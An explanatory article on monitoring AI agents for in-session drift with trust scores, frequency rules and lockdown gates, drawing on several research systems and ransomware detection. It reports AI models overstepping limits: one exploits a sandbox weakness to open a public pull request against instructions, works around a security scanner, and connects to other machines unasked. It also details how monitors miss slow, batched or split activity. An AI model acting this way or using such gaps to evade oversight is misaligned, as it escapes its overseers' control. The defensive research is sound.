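# Trust scores and automatic lockdown for AI agents whose behaviour drifts during a session

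## Why single-action checks miss drift during a session

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are software functions that read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. After a user makes a request, the model proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next action, repeating this loop until the task ends or someone stops it. Each proposed action is a tool call. A session is the whole run, from the user's request until the loop stops. The gate is the software between the model and its tools that allows, holds or refuses each tool call.

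An agent drifts when it begins a session on its assigned task and later acts outside it. Some monitors respond with a running trust score, which falls as suspicious behaviour accumulates, or a risk score, which rises. When the score crosses a threshold, the gate that checks the agent's calls imposes a lockdown mode with fewer permissions. Monitors keep such a score because a gate that judges each call in isolation can miss drift.

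### An example session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent makes four ordinary calls: it runs the test, opens the test file, opens the function under test and searches for other code that uses the function. Then it calls its file-reading tool 40 times within a minute, always on files in the project. After that, it tries three times to open a file of cloud credentials, and the gate refuses each time.

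A gate with a fixed list of rules (project files are readable, tests are runnable, the credentials file is off limits) handles 47 calls in this session. It allows 44 and refuses three, and every decision is correct under its rules. Coding agents have to read source files, and the fortieth read looks like the first. After the third refusal, the gate is in the same state as before the first call. The agent keeps all its permissions and can look for a copy of the credentials somewhere the rules don't cover.

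A gate that keeps a record of earlier calls can use that record to judge the same 47 requests. It can compare the 40 reads with the number that test repairs usually need, and it can detect that the agent went back to the credentials file after a plain refusal. Neither fact proves much alone, because an honest agent can read 40 files while tracing a function used throughout a large codebase, and may well open the wrong file when looking for a missing configuration value. But the combination is more suspicious than any single call, and the gate can act before a fourth attempt.

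### Harm from permitted calls

The fixed rules in the example did at least stop the attempts on the credentials. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor of the same name, describes a case in which no call breaks a rule. An attacker plants a log entry that repeatedly induces an agent to restart a service. The agent has authority to make each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. A rule about restarts catches this only if it counts them.

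Counting does not help when the problem is where the data came from. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll records, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step is routine, but together they send salary data outside the company. The paper describes a gate that checks each action, just before it takes effect, against a record of what earlier calls in the session returned. The gate builds this record from its own observation points rather than from the agent's account of where a value came from, so it can recognise a phone number from the contacts list in a later outgoing email. The record does not capture data movement along routes the gate does not observe.

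A more general problem with judging actions by their content is that the same action can be malicious in one situation and legitimate in another. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in an agent's surroundings. For every task, one of the authors constructed an ordinary situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. For example, one attack moves $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000, which is also how someone might move a house deposit under a daily transfer limit. The exercise doesn't show that such innocent cases are common, and a bank would still have reason to check the transfers. But it suggests that examining the single action more closely will not be enough.

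Siu and colleagues want a system to check at every step who issued the command, whether the overall objective is authorised, whether the action serves that objective, and whether information stays within its boundaries. A trust score measures none of these directly, only whether the agent's behaviour has become unusual or its actions have been refused. This is weaker evidence, but a gate can collect it without knowing who wrote which instruction.

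### Three causes of drift

The 40 reads and three refusals could have quite different causes. For example, a comment in one of the first files the agent opened might contain a planted instruction to collect the project's secrets, and the agent might treat it as part of its job. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it rather than addressing the agent directly.

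A compromised skill or tool can produce the same calls. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and tools come with descriptions the model reads to learn how to use them. An attacker who alters either one reaches the agent through material the system normally treats as trusted. Du and colleagues designed their defence, RATION, assuming that tool descriptions are trustworthy. When they ran attacks tuned against it, the successful ones mainly exploited those descriptions. A separate safeguard that restored the trusted descriptions before each run stopped most of the successful attacks, with little change in completed work.

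An agent can also exceed a legitimate task unprompted, with no attacker involved. Siu and colleagues describe a support agent that investigates one customer's failed login, decides that the password policy is to blame, and starts changing password rules for the whole organisation. Small obstacles can be enough to trigger this. In one set of runs by Du and colleagues, the user named a web page that did not exist, and an agent without any defence behaved unsafely in 83.3% of the runs. Unsafe behaviour included probing addresses that the user had never mentioned. When the site instead rejected requests for arriving too fast, the agent behaved unsafely in 11.1% of runs.

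### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a real case of unprompted overreach by an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's own instructions ask for a pull request on GitHub, a public proposal to change the code, and the model followed those instead. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and opened the pull request.

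OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. The case does not fit its category perfectly. As in a prompt injection, the conflicting instruction came from text in the surroundings, but nobody had put it there to mislead, and the user's instruction was clear.

In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model, and the model worked around it through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking individual actions is no longer enough for models that run for hours or days, and it paused internal access. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm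 was false. OpenAI doesn't describe a score or threshold, so this is an example of sequence monitoring generally, not specifically of a trust score.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI itself judged every miss to be of low severity. The post gives no catch or false-alarm rates. It also describes further training against unwanted actions, including training to retain instructions over long runs, so the weeks without a serious incident since access returned are weak evidence of the monitor's own effect. In one miss, the model connected to its owner's other machines, then tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines, with no good reason to do either. This resembles the three refused attempts in the example session.

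Overreach has remained a problem since. In September OpenAI halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in testing was willing to go beyond its task without checking first, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. The same trade-off applies to monitoring, since an agent that persists usefully and one that persists in the wrong direction can look alike for many calls.

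### Risk-based access control before agents

The idea of deciding access by measured risk is older than language models. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, examined how the government controls classified information. The Washington Times (2004) reported that JASON found the system dated from the 1940s and was basically unchanged. The system classified a document once, by the damage its disclosure might do. JASON wanted decisions to depend on the risk of each transaction instead. For example, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen carries less risk than handing over a paper copy.

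Researchers at IBM and the US Defense Department took up access control that adapts to a quantified risk, as in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* by Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues. *A Mechanism for Risk Adaptive Access Control (RAdAC)*, a set of slides by Gregory (2007), comes closer to a lockdown because it describes a system that can both extend and revoke privileges as risk changes. Zero-trust security later brought a related practice to ordinary corporate networks. A user or device earns no lasting trust by being inside the network, and the system keeps re-evaluating access while a connection is open.

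Du and colleagues note that risk-based access control was not widely adopted, perhaps because conventional permissions worked well enough for people. Those permissions are often broad, on the assumptions that most users act in good faith, that audits and punishment deter the rest, and that a person can take only a limited number of actions in an hour. Agents undermine these assumptions because they act at machine speed, are not deterred by consequences, and may take actions that are technically permissible but that a human user would rarely take. Du and colleagues therefore propose assigning a risk to each access, adding up the risk over the session and comparing the total with a limit.

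This argument rests on the differences between agents and people, and speed is perhaps its weakest part. Forty file reads in a minute would be extraordinary for a human developer but may be unremarkable for a coding agent, so speed makes a limit on total risk more necessary without showing what the limit should be. RATION sets its limits using records of earlier agent runs on similar tasks, which at least compares agents with agents.

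### Permissions that grow during a session

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found that the dominant pattern is "expand-only", meaning that the user can widen what the agent may do during a session, but nothing narrows it again. Their examples include the "always allow" button in Anthropic's Claude Code and the session-wide permissions that accumulate in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Some systems, such as the cloud machines of the agent Manus, set boundaries at the start that do not change during the session.

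A single request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and people click "always allow" to make them stop. If the developer in the example session had done this for file reading at the second call, no human would have checked the 40 reads that followed.

Wang and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the exceptions. Their main text counts two systems that support any narrowing of permissions, Cursor's administrator policy and the agent OpenClaw, while their appendix adds edits to Claude Code's settings. In all three, a person has to change a policy or a configuration, and they observe that users rarely do so after widening a boundary. Their survey relied on public documentation, so vendors may run internal controls that it could not count. In the documented systems, though, permissions normally widen, and narrowing them automatically in response to the agent's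 own behaviour would reverse that pattern.

### Measuring attacks and completed work

Tests of these defences report two main quantities. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The task success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent completes the user's own task, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. (Du and colleagues call it utility.)

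An agent can do the user's work and the attacker's in the same run. Du and colleagues ran an undefended agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on AgentDojo. In the attacked runs, the attacker succeeded 62.5% of the time and the user's task succeeded 58.2% of the time, so both succeeded in at least a fifth of the runs. Without an attack, the agent completed 86.0% of the tasks, so an attack can considerably reduce how much of the user's work gets done even when no defence interferes.

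Neither the attack success rate nor the task success rate captures all of a gate's effects. If an attacker in the example session wanted the cloud credentials, the run counts as a failed attack whether the gate locked the agent down after the second refusal or did nothing, because the fixed rule had already protected the file. The lockdown changes the result only if the agent would otherwise have found another route to the credentials. The attack success rate also leaves out overreach without an attacker, so researchers have to count those unsafe runs separately, as Du and colleagues did with the missing web page. A false lockdown, imposed on an agent that was doing its assigned work, lowers the task success rate only if it keeps the agent from finishing, not if it delays the agent or requires the user's help.

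## Drift signals and what they indicate

A drift signal is an observable event or count that is more likely when an agent has drifted than when it has not. Its strength depends on the ratio between those two likelihoods. An event that occurs in nearly every hijacked session is weak evidence if it also occurs in most sessions that were not hijacked. Nearly every signal that monitors collect has an ordinary explanation, so much of the work of interpreting signals is finding other facts that make that explanation more or less likely.

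### Rapid file enumeration

Enumeration means going through many files to find out what is there. An agent can do it by listing folders, opening files one after another, or running one command that searches a whole directory tree. In the log of the example session, it appears as 40 nearly identical lines, a second or two apart. Each line shows the same tool with a new path, and the agent makes no edits, runs no tests and sends the user no messages in between.

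Enumeration often comes before theft because an intruder seldom knows where the valuable files are. Attackers who plant instructions for an agent usually write them without having seen the machine it runs on. The instructions therefore have to be general, such as an order to collect anything that looks like a key, and the agent has to look around to carry them out. A program that encrypts or deletes someone's documents must also find them first. Enumeration is attractive as a warning because it usually happens before anyone has lost anything.

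Legitimate coding work can produce the same log lines, such as when an agent looks for all the code that calls a widely used function. A dependency scan, which checks a project's outside packages for known flaws or outdated versions, may open hundreds of small files in folders the agent has never touched. The number of reads alone can't distinguish these cases from a search for secrets, but a gate can use other information too.

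The folder is the easiest thing to check. All 40 reads in the example stay inside the project, which fits the task, whereas a sweep through the user's home directory or browser profile would need more explanation. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers often keep passwords and keys in a file called .env in the project folder.

File type is a useful signal when an agent reads selectively. An agent repairing a test in a Python project needs Python files and perhaps some configuration. If it skips the source code and reads cryptographic key files, spreadsheets and database exports, the types of files it reads are more suspicious than the number.

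Establishing how the reads relate to the task takes more work. In the example, the agent's fourth call searched for other code that uses the function under test and returned a list of files. A gate that kept the list could check the 40 reads against it. If 38 of the files it read are on the list, the agent is almost certainly tracing callers. If only two are, the reads need another explanation, which may still be innocent because one file often leads to another that the search did not return.

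The agent's actions after the reads are usually the most informative signal. A legitimate search tends to end in an edit, a test run or an answer to the user, while an agent collecting secrets goes on to pack the files, encode them or send them somewhere. But this evidence comes last. Once the agent has read a secret, its contents are in the model's context, and even a short message or a web address can carry them out. A gate can still stop that outgoing call if the earlier reads have made it stricter, so enumeration is a good reason to check later calls more closely rather than lock the agent down immediately.

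### ClawSentry's frequency rules

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source gate that works with four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It has three default rules about how often an agent calls tools. The table applies them to the example session, assuming the 40 reads are spread evenly over the minute.

| Default rule | Example session | Outcome |
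|---|---|---|
| At least 10 calls to one tool in 5 seconds | 3 or 4 reads in any 5 seconds | Not reached |
| At least 20 calls to one tool in 60 seconds | 40 reads | Reached at the twentieth read |
| At least 60 calls in total in 60 seconds | 47 calls in the whole session | Not reached |

Only the second rule fires, about half a minute into the reading. But coding agents can issue several reads at once, and ten reads within five seconds would also trigger the first rule, which ClawSentry treats as more serious. ClawSentry sets the session-history part of its risk assessment to 2 under the first rule and to at least 1 under the other two, then weights it against other evidence. Operators can change all of these numbers.

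ClawSentry classes a plain read of an ordinary project file as low risk before it calculates any score, unless signs of injection or later evidence cancel this shortcut. Each of the 40 reads would normally pass this way, so the high count would matter mainly for later calls that are scored, such as the attempts to access the credentials file. This is appropriate because the reads alone don't justify stopping the agent.

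However, a rule that counts calls can miss files. If the agent ran one shell command that searched every file on the disk, ClawSentry would count a single call. An agent that read 19 files a minute would read 1,140 files in an hour without reaching the second limit. Wang and colleagues tested their system with its review of skill packages and its memory of refused actions switched off, but they did not test the frequency rules this way, so it is unknown how often honest coding agents trigger them. A monitor that learns its limits from past runs, as RATION does, might set quite different ones.

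### Ransomware detection as a precedent

Security researchers faced much the same problem with ransomware before agents existed. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. It reads through large numbers of files using permissions that ordinary programs also have, and backup and compression programs do the same for legitimate reasons. *GuardFS* (von der Assen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early answer, a 2016 Windows tool called CryptoLock. It gave each running program a reputation score, similar to an agent's trust score, based on how suspicious its behaviour had been over time.

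Later detectors measured more. *SHIELD* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that monitors the disk from outside the operating system and records 25 features of each read or write, 17 of which come from the structure of the file system. These include the number of bytes changed, whether the operation touched file contents or the file system's own records, and how many inodes it accessed. An inode is the record that a Linux file system keeps for each file, so the inode count approximates how many files a program is touching.

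SHIELD also measures the change in entropy when a program overwrites data. For a block of data, entropy is

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b),

where p(b) is the share of bytes in the block that have the value b, and the sum runs over all 256 possible values. The result lies between 0 and 8 bits. Ordinary text uses some byte values much more than others and scores fairly low, while encrypted data uses all of them about equally and scores close to 8. Compressed archives and photographs also score high, so this feature has its own innocent explanation.

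To make the test difficult, Raz and colleagues compared ten ransomware families with ten harmless programs, several of which use the disk heavily. The harmless programs included the compression program 7Zip, the encryption program Veracrypt, the file wiper Eraser and the search tool Ultrasearch. Each program ran for six minutes on each of three disk images, producing nearly 500,000 disk actions in all. On average, ransomware wrote more, raised entropy more and touched more files than the harmless programs, but it created and removed fewer files. None of these averages was enough to identify ransomware, because many of the features rise and fall together.

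Classifiers that combined the features did much better. The best one judged stretches of 100 disk actions and was right in 97.29% of cases, and 99% of the stretches it flagged came from ransomware. Raz and colleagues report false alarms in at most 3.6% of cases for harmless programs outside the training set, but they describe this check, which covered five programs, as small and exploratory.

The classifier was much more accurate with longer stretches of disk activity. On ten ransomware families it had never encountered, its average accuracy was 76.42% when based on two disk actions at a time and 94.59% when based on 100. For one family, Expiro, accuracy rose from 46.33% to 95.00%. A few file operations are therefore weak evidence, even for a detector that can inspect the data being written. A computer performs 100 disk actions almost instantly, but an agent may make fewer than 100 tool calls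 in a whole session, so a gate often has to rely on a much shorter record.

GuardFS is a layer between programs and the normal Linux file system. For each running process, it counts reads and writes and records the lowest, average and highest entropy of the data over periods of 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Von der Assen and colleagues removed file paths and extensions from the training data so that the classifier could not memorise details of the test set. For an agent with a stated task, paths and file types are more useful, because the gate can compare them with what the task needs.

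Von der Assen and colleagues used a busy file-transfer server as their harmless workload, including uploads of ZIP archives and images with high entropy. In a separate test, GuardFS raised no false alert when a backup program packed 977 files into a compressed archive. The backup resembles an agent's sweep through a project, but it was one workload on one system. When they trained the classifier on two ransomware samples and tested it on a third, accuracy ranged from 94.71% to 100%. Accuracy can overstate a detector's performance here, because only 1.7% of the recorded system calls in the data for the slowest sample were malicious, and a detector that never raised an alarm would also score well on that data.

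Two of the samples were harder to catch, for reasons that also apply to agents. DarkRadiation spreads its work over many subprocesses, so the counts for each one are less informative, and accuracy was lowest on this sample. An agent that splits its reading among several sub-agents would weaken a frequency rule in the same way unless the gate adds up their calls. The other, roar, encrypts slowly and pauses between bursts. Detecting it took up to 44 seconds in tests on a live device, but it encrypted only three files before GuardFS detected it, compared with 35 for DarkRadiation.

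Acting slowly hinders ransomware, which needs to encrypt many files, but it may barely hinder a thief who needs only one credentials file. SHIELD partly addresses this by judging a fixed number of disk actions rather than a fixed period of time, so an attacker gains little by waiting. ClawSentry's frequency rules all use time windows measured in seconds.

Ransomware detection is a better precedent for detecting destruction than for detecting theft. Raz and colleagues found that ransomware families share a pattern of overwriting files, but differ enough in how they read files beforehand to help tell them apart. An agent can steal credentials without overwriting anything, so the most dependable part of the pattern may be missing. Ransomware can also work much faster than the agent in the example session. LockBit reportedly encrypts up to 20,000 files a minute, 500 times the session's reading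 rate. Von der Assen and colleagues note that when real ransomware attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, and the same problem applies to agents.

### Refused calls and repeated attempts

A refused call is stronger evidence of drift than a high rate of permitted calls, because the agent has tried to do something the rules forbid. A first refusal may mean only that the agent did not know the rule or tried to open the wrong file. A second attempt on the same target is stronger evidence, because the agent has now received the refusal. Even then, the software around the model may be retrying automatically, or the agent may have mistaken the refusal message for a temporary fault.

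Simple repeats are easy to count, but an agent can also seek the same result in another way. If it fails to open a file with its reading tool, it might try to print the file with a shell command, then write a short script to do it. ClawSentry reduces each call to its intended effect and target, so a shell command and a file tool that read the same credentials count as the same effect. It records refused effects for the session. Fixed rules recognise exact repeats, and in less certain cases a language model judges whether the new action continues a refused one. The model cannot decide how the gate responds.

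In the example session, the second and third attempts on the credentials file are exact repeats, the simplest case for this kind of memory. OpenAI's long-running model got around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. That case is much harder, because a gate has to detect the same goal across several partial actions.

ClawSentry's record of refused effects was triggered 483 times in 300 runs on tasks with malicious skills, or about 1.6 times per run. Wang and colleagues do not give a count for clean sessions, so the signal's likelihood ratio is unknown.

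### Sensitive targets

Even a single access to some files is suspicious. ClawSentry's examples are the Linux password file, the folder that holds a user's remote-login keys, and .env files. If a powerful tool such as a shell acts on a credential or system file, ClawSentry rates the call as critical, whatever the agent did before. Because a gate needs no history to detect this signal, an ordinary fixed rule can act on it too, as in the example session.

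Some jobs give an agent an innocent reason to open these files. An agent that deploys software may need a key, and one that investigates a failed database connection may need to look in .env. Wang and colleagues met a version of this problem in their own evaluation. The benchmark ran its agents as administrators inside containers, and its tasks legitimately stored data and results in locations that ClawSentry's rules treat as sensitive. The researchers therefore had the test software declare each task's legitimate file locations in advance. These declarations could come only through channels the operator controlled, so text planted by an attacker could not widen the agent's permissions.

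This design is reasonable, but it means the evaluation measured the signal with help from someone who knew the proper targets. A company that uses the same rules without declaring those targets would probably get more false alarms.

### First use of a tool or domain

An agent that contacts a new internet domain or uses a tool for the first time in a session may be following someone else's instructions, or it may have reached the next stage of its work. In the example session, three of the agent's first four calls used a tool for the first time, and all three were proper.

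Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, worked out a fixed vocabulary for changes of this kind. Their system watches tool servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It judges the servers rather than the agent, but a compromised server can be the cause of an agent's drift, and many of the signals apply to both. The list has 11 entries:

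- a change in the server's description of its tools, or in the number of tools
- contact with a new domain, or a connection to a new network address
- a shift in the output, or a spike in errors
- a file write, the start of a new process, or the reading of a sensitive file
- a request for an API key (a password for software), or instructions inside the tool's output

By default, after every third call to a server, a language model compares recent calls with the first five. It rates the drift from 1 to 5 and names the signals it relied on, which must come from the list. According to the prompt, changes alone are not malicious, and new domains in particular can be benign. High ratings are reserved for behaviour that conflicts with a tool's description or has risky side effects.

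Applying this to an agent requires a different baseline. A server that reports the weather should do roughly the same thing on each call, whereas an agent moves from reading to editing to testing, and each stage brings new actions. Checking whether the task needs a new domain is more useful than checking whether the agent has visited it before. MCPShield does something similar in a separate step, in which a model lists the domains each call requires and a guard limits connections to those domains.

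The tests suggest that the drift signals help mostly against the attacks they were made for, "rug pulls", in which a server behaves well at first and turns malicious later. The stage that uses the 11 signals caught between 1.43% and 26.73% of these attacks, depending on which model ran the system. Two earlier stages had already caught most of the rest. The signal stage caught none of the attacks in the other five sets, largely because few reached it.

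The choice of model also affected how often the full system wrongly flagged harmless servers, with an average of 2.35% for GPT-4o-mini and 29.41% for Qwen3-235B. Zhou and colleagues present the results as evidence that the system does not rely on refusing too much, which is hard to accept for Qwen3-235B. The same instructions and list of signals can evidently lead to very different judgements.

### Writes in a read-only task

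A mismatch between the agent's actions and the session's purpose is closer to the meaning of drift than any count. If a user asks for a summary of some files and the agent starts to change them, something has gone wrong even if the agent has permission to write. The documentation page *Drift Detection* describes a gate called Arbiter that checks for this mismatch. Arbiter classifies each tool call as read, write, delete or administer using patterns in the tool's name, and uses keywords to sort the session's declared intent into a tier.

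| Declared intent | Example keywords | Operations that raise no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Read | read, analyze, search, get | Read |
| Write | write, create, update, edit | Read, write |
| Admin | manage, configure, deploy, delete | All |
| Unknown | No keyword matches | No check takes place |

If several keywords match, Arbiter applies the highest tier. For example, an intent to "read and manage servers" counts as administration, so the agent can do anything without being flagged. By default, Arbiter only logs a mismatch and lets the call proceed, which the documentation recommends while operators are learning how their agents behave. Operators can later switch to blocking such calls.

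The comparison takes little compute and is easy to understand, but its result depends on how the intent is worded. Suppose the developer in the example session declares the intent "repair a failing test". This contains none of the default keywords, so Arbiter runs no check. If the developer writes "get the failing test to pass", the word "get" makes the session read-only, and Arbiter flags the edit that repairs the test as an anomaly. If the developer writes "update the code so that the test passes", Arbiter treats both reads and writes as normal, so it accepts the repair but also fails to flag the 40 reads or the attempts to read the credentials.

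Operators can adapt the keywords to their own vocabulary, which would fix the first two problems. The third is built into the method, which classifies actions by only four types of operation and so cannot distinguish a source file from a password file. Tool names also reveal little when a tool is general, because a shell command can read, write, delete or administer under the same name. Comparing actions with a declared purpose is still a sound idea, and the check would work best for narrow jobs such as reporting, where any write is unexpected.

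### Bursts of errors and unusual token use

A run of errors can mean that an agent is probing for access by guessing addresses or trying commands it lacks permission to run. But errors are also a normal part of software work. The task in the example session starts with a test that is supposed to fail, and an outage at an outside service can produce dozens more errors without any change in the agent.

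Repeated failures of the same test as the agent edits the relevant code suggest ordinary debugging, but permission errors across unrelated files suggest probing. Errors may also help cause drift. In experiments by Du and colleagues, a missing web page led an undefended agent to behave unsafely in most runs. A burst of errors can therefore justify closer attention even if the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

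Token use is a weaker signal. Tokens are the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes, so their count shows roughly how much text an agent is processing. A sudden rise could come from a long planted instruction, bulk reading of files or an agent stuck in a loop, but it could equally come from one long log file.

Normal token use varies widely. Without MCPShield running, GPT-4o-mini used an average of about 245 tokens in one of Zhou and colleagues' test sets and about 3,214 in another. A single limit for both would be too loose for the first or too strict for the second. ClawSentry's risk dimensions, MCPShield's list and Arbiter's comparison all leave out token counts. Token counts are probably most useful for catching runaway costs, though they may be linked to drift when other signals appear at the same time.

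### Where monitors collect signals

The same action can look different depending on where a monitor observes it. An agent's own log records the user's request, the model's messages and the tool calls, so it is the best place to learn what the agent was trying to do. It is a less reliable record of what happened, because it may show that the agent ran a script without showing which files the script opened. If an attacker gains control of the machine, the log may also be false. Raz and colleagues placed SHIELD outside the operating system because an attacker with full control can shut down security software and alter the records kept there.

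The gate receives each call before it takes effect, so it is the natural place to refuse one. It can also evaluate the call together with the declared task and earlier refusals. But it gets little information about what happens after the tool starts. For example, a call to run a project's test suite is one event at the gate, whatever the tests then do. ClawSentry sends scripts it cannot interpret to a language model for review, which helps if the danger is visible in the script.

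The gate has even less information about what outside tool servers do. Under MCP, the agent's side receives whatever answer the server returns, but by default no record of the files the server opened or the connections it made. Operators can add such tracing when they run the server themselves, but usually not when someone else does.

The agent programs that ClawSentry supports offer no way to withdraw a result once a tool has returned it, so ClawSentry analyses results while the agent continues. A planted instruction in a web page can therefore raise the suspicion level for the next call only if the analysis finishes before that call arrives.

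The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every file access, new process and network connection, so a monitor there can record what a script did after the gate let it start. Sysdig, a security vendor that sells this kind of monitoring, reports about seven processes for each action in an agent's log. The ratio presumably varies with the work, but it gives some idea of how much activity a log of tool calls can leave out.

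The kernel records that a process opened 40 files but not why, because it has no access to the user's request or to the search results that led the agent to those files. Matching each process to the right session is also difficult when several agents share a machine or one agent starts many subprocesses. The kernel doesn't record what happens on a remote server, and an attacker who controls the kernel can hide their activity from it.

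A monitor can combine these views if it can match their records. In the example session, the kernel could confirm that the 40 reads happened and reveal any others that a script made, while the gate could check the files against the agent's earlier search. If the agent had used one recursive search command instead of 40 reads, the gate's frequency rule would have counted one call, and only the kernel monitor would have recorded the number of files read.

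## Scoring one action

When an agent proposes a call, the gate may have several pieces of evidence about it, such as the tool chosen, the file named and the agent's earlier actions in the session. A score combines these into one number, so the gate can apply the same cut-offs to very different calls. The formula determines which calls the gate treats as equally dangerous.

### ClawSentry's formula

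ClawSentry, the open-source gate for coding agents, rates each call on six dimensions. The ranges below come from the documentation Wang and colleagues publish with the software.

- **D1, tool danger (0 to 3).** A file-reading tool gets 0 and a shell gets 3.
- **D2, target sensitivity (0 to 3).** The folder for temporary files gets 0 and the Linux password file gets 3.
- **D3, command danger (0 to 3).** A command that lists a folder gets 0, and one that deletes a whole folder tree without asking gets 3.
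- **D4, session history (0 to 2).** This is the higher of two signals, one for recent high-risk actions and one for the frequency rules.
- **D5, lack of trust (0 to 2).** The gate's own records of the agent and its workspace determine this value, and missing records count as a risk.
- **D6, signs of planted instructions (0 to 3).** Examples are hidden commands or invisible characters in an outside document.

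Wang and colleagues combine the six values in two steps:

B = w123·max(D1, D2, D3) + w4·D4 + w5·D5

S = B·(1 + λ·D6/3)

B is a base score for the action and its setting, and S is the final score. The security tests used a strict preset with w123 = 0.40, w4 = 0.25, w5 = 0.15 and λ = 0.70. Under this preset, risk is medium from 0.50, high from 1.20 and critical from 1.80. The software documentation gives λ as 0.5, so the results below apply to the test preset, not to every installation.

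### Two calls from the example session

The table shows the scores for an early read of a project file and for the first attempt to access the cloud credentials. In this example, the agent and workspace are trusted, ClawSentry has found no planted instructions, and the attempt comes immediately after the 40 reads.

| | Project file | Credentials file |
|---|---|---|
| D1, tool danger | 0 | 0 |
| D2, target sensitivity | 0 | 3 |
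| D3, command danger | 0 | 0 |
| D4, session history | 0 | 1 |
| D5, lack of trust | 0 | 0 |
| D6, planted instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Score S | 0 | 1.45 |
| Risk level | Low | High |

For the credentials file, B = 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.45. Since D6 is 0, the multiplier is 1 and S is also 1.45. If ClawSentry had found the strongest signs of planted instructions, S would be 1.45 × 1.70 = 2.465, which is critical.

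The 40 reads contribute only 0.25 to this result. Without them the attempt would score 1.20, which is the cut-off for high risk. Even after the twentieth read triggers a frequency rule and D4 rises to 1, the formula gives the later project reads a low score of 0.25.

Under this preset, the action itself can contribute at most 1.20 and the session history at most 0.50. A trusted agent's score therefore cannot exceed 1.70 without signs of planted instructions, however often the agent tries to open the credentials file. ClawSentry relies on its memory of refused actions to catch the repeated attempts. It also has separate rules that rate some calls as critical without using the formula.

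### Why it takes a maximum and multiplies

The first three dimensions often measure the same danger in different ways. Suppose an agent prints the credentials file with a shell command. The tool is dangerous and the target is sensitive, so D1 and D2 are both 3. Adding them would contribute 0.40 × 6 = 2.40, twice as much as when the agent opens the file with an ordinary reading tool, even though it learns the same secret either way. Wang and colleagues take the maximum so that several descriptions of one effect do not count as independent evidence.

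Taking the maximum also discards information when the dimensions describe different things. Deleting a folder of temporary files and deleting a user's login keys both contribute 1.20, because the command alone gets the top rating. Similarly, an action with three moderate ratings of 2 scores the same as an action with one 2 and lower ratings elsewhere.

The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) treats combined evidence in the opposite way. It scores each step from 0 to 1 on three kinds of departure from the user's task. Role measures how far the agent strays from the scope it was given, Goal how far it strays from the user's objective, and Evidence how far its actions go beyond what it has observed. The monitor takes a weighted average of the three scores, then adds an extra amount if all three exceed 0.40.

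The extra amount is 0.25 times the geometric mean of how far each axis has moved from 0.40 towards 1. If all three axes are at 0.70, each has covered half of that distance, so the monitor adds 0.125 to their average of 0.70. If one axis falls to 0.40, the monitor adds nothing. He and colleagues include the extra amount because several modest departures can together mean that the agent has left its task. This makes sense for axes that can fail independently, but ClawSentry's labels overlap, so taking the maximum suits them.

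ClawSentry multiplies by the evidence of planted instructions because such instructions matter more when the agent is about to do something powerful. If the formula instead added as much as 0.70 for them, a false alarm from the injection detector could raise every harmless file read to medium risk. Multiplication leaves a base score of 0 unchanged but raises the score of the credentials read by just over 1.

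The drawback is that even very strong evidence has no effect on a base score of 0. An agent that has just read an order to collect secrets may begin by opening ordinary files, and the formula scores those reads 0 if the session is trusted and has no bad history. ClawSentry partly compensates by cancelling its usual shortcut for plain reads when it finds signs of injection, so other rules can still send the call for review.

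### Scoring by lasting change

Another approach is to rate a command by what it does to the computer. He and colleagues tested nine measures of single steps, including one they call the State Transition Operator. For this measure, a language model rates each command only by how much lasting change it makes, ignoring the agent's intent, role and task.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Listing, printing or searching files |
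| 0.3 | Creating a folder or a small temporary file |
| 0.7 | Copying files, packing them into an archive, editing a configuration file |
| 1.0 | Deleting files, changing permissions, adding a user |

On this scale, all 40 reads in the example session score 0.0, as do the three attempts to get the credentials. A theft would probably first affect the score when the agent packed the files into an archive. If the agent sent the files without packing them, the theft might never affect the score, because sending a message changes little on the agent's machine.

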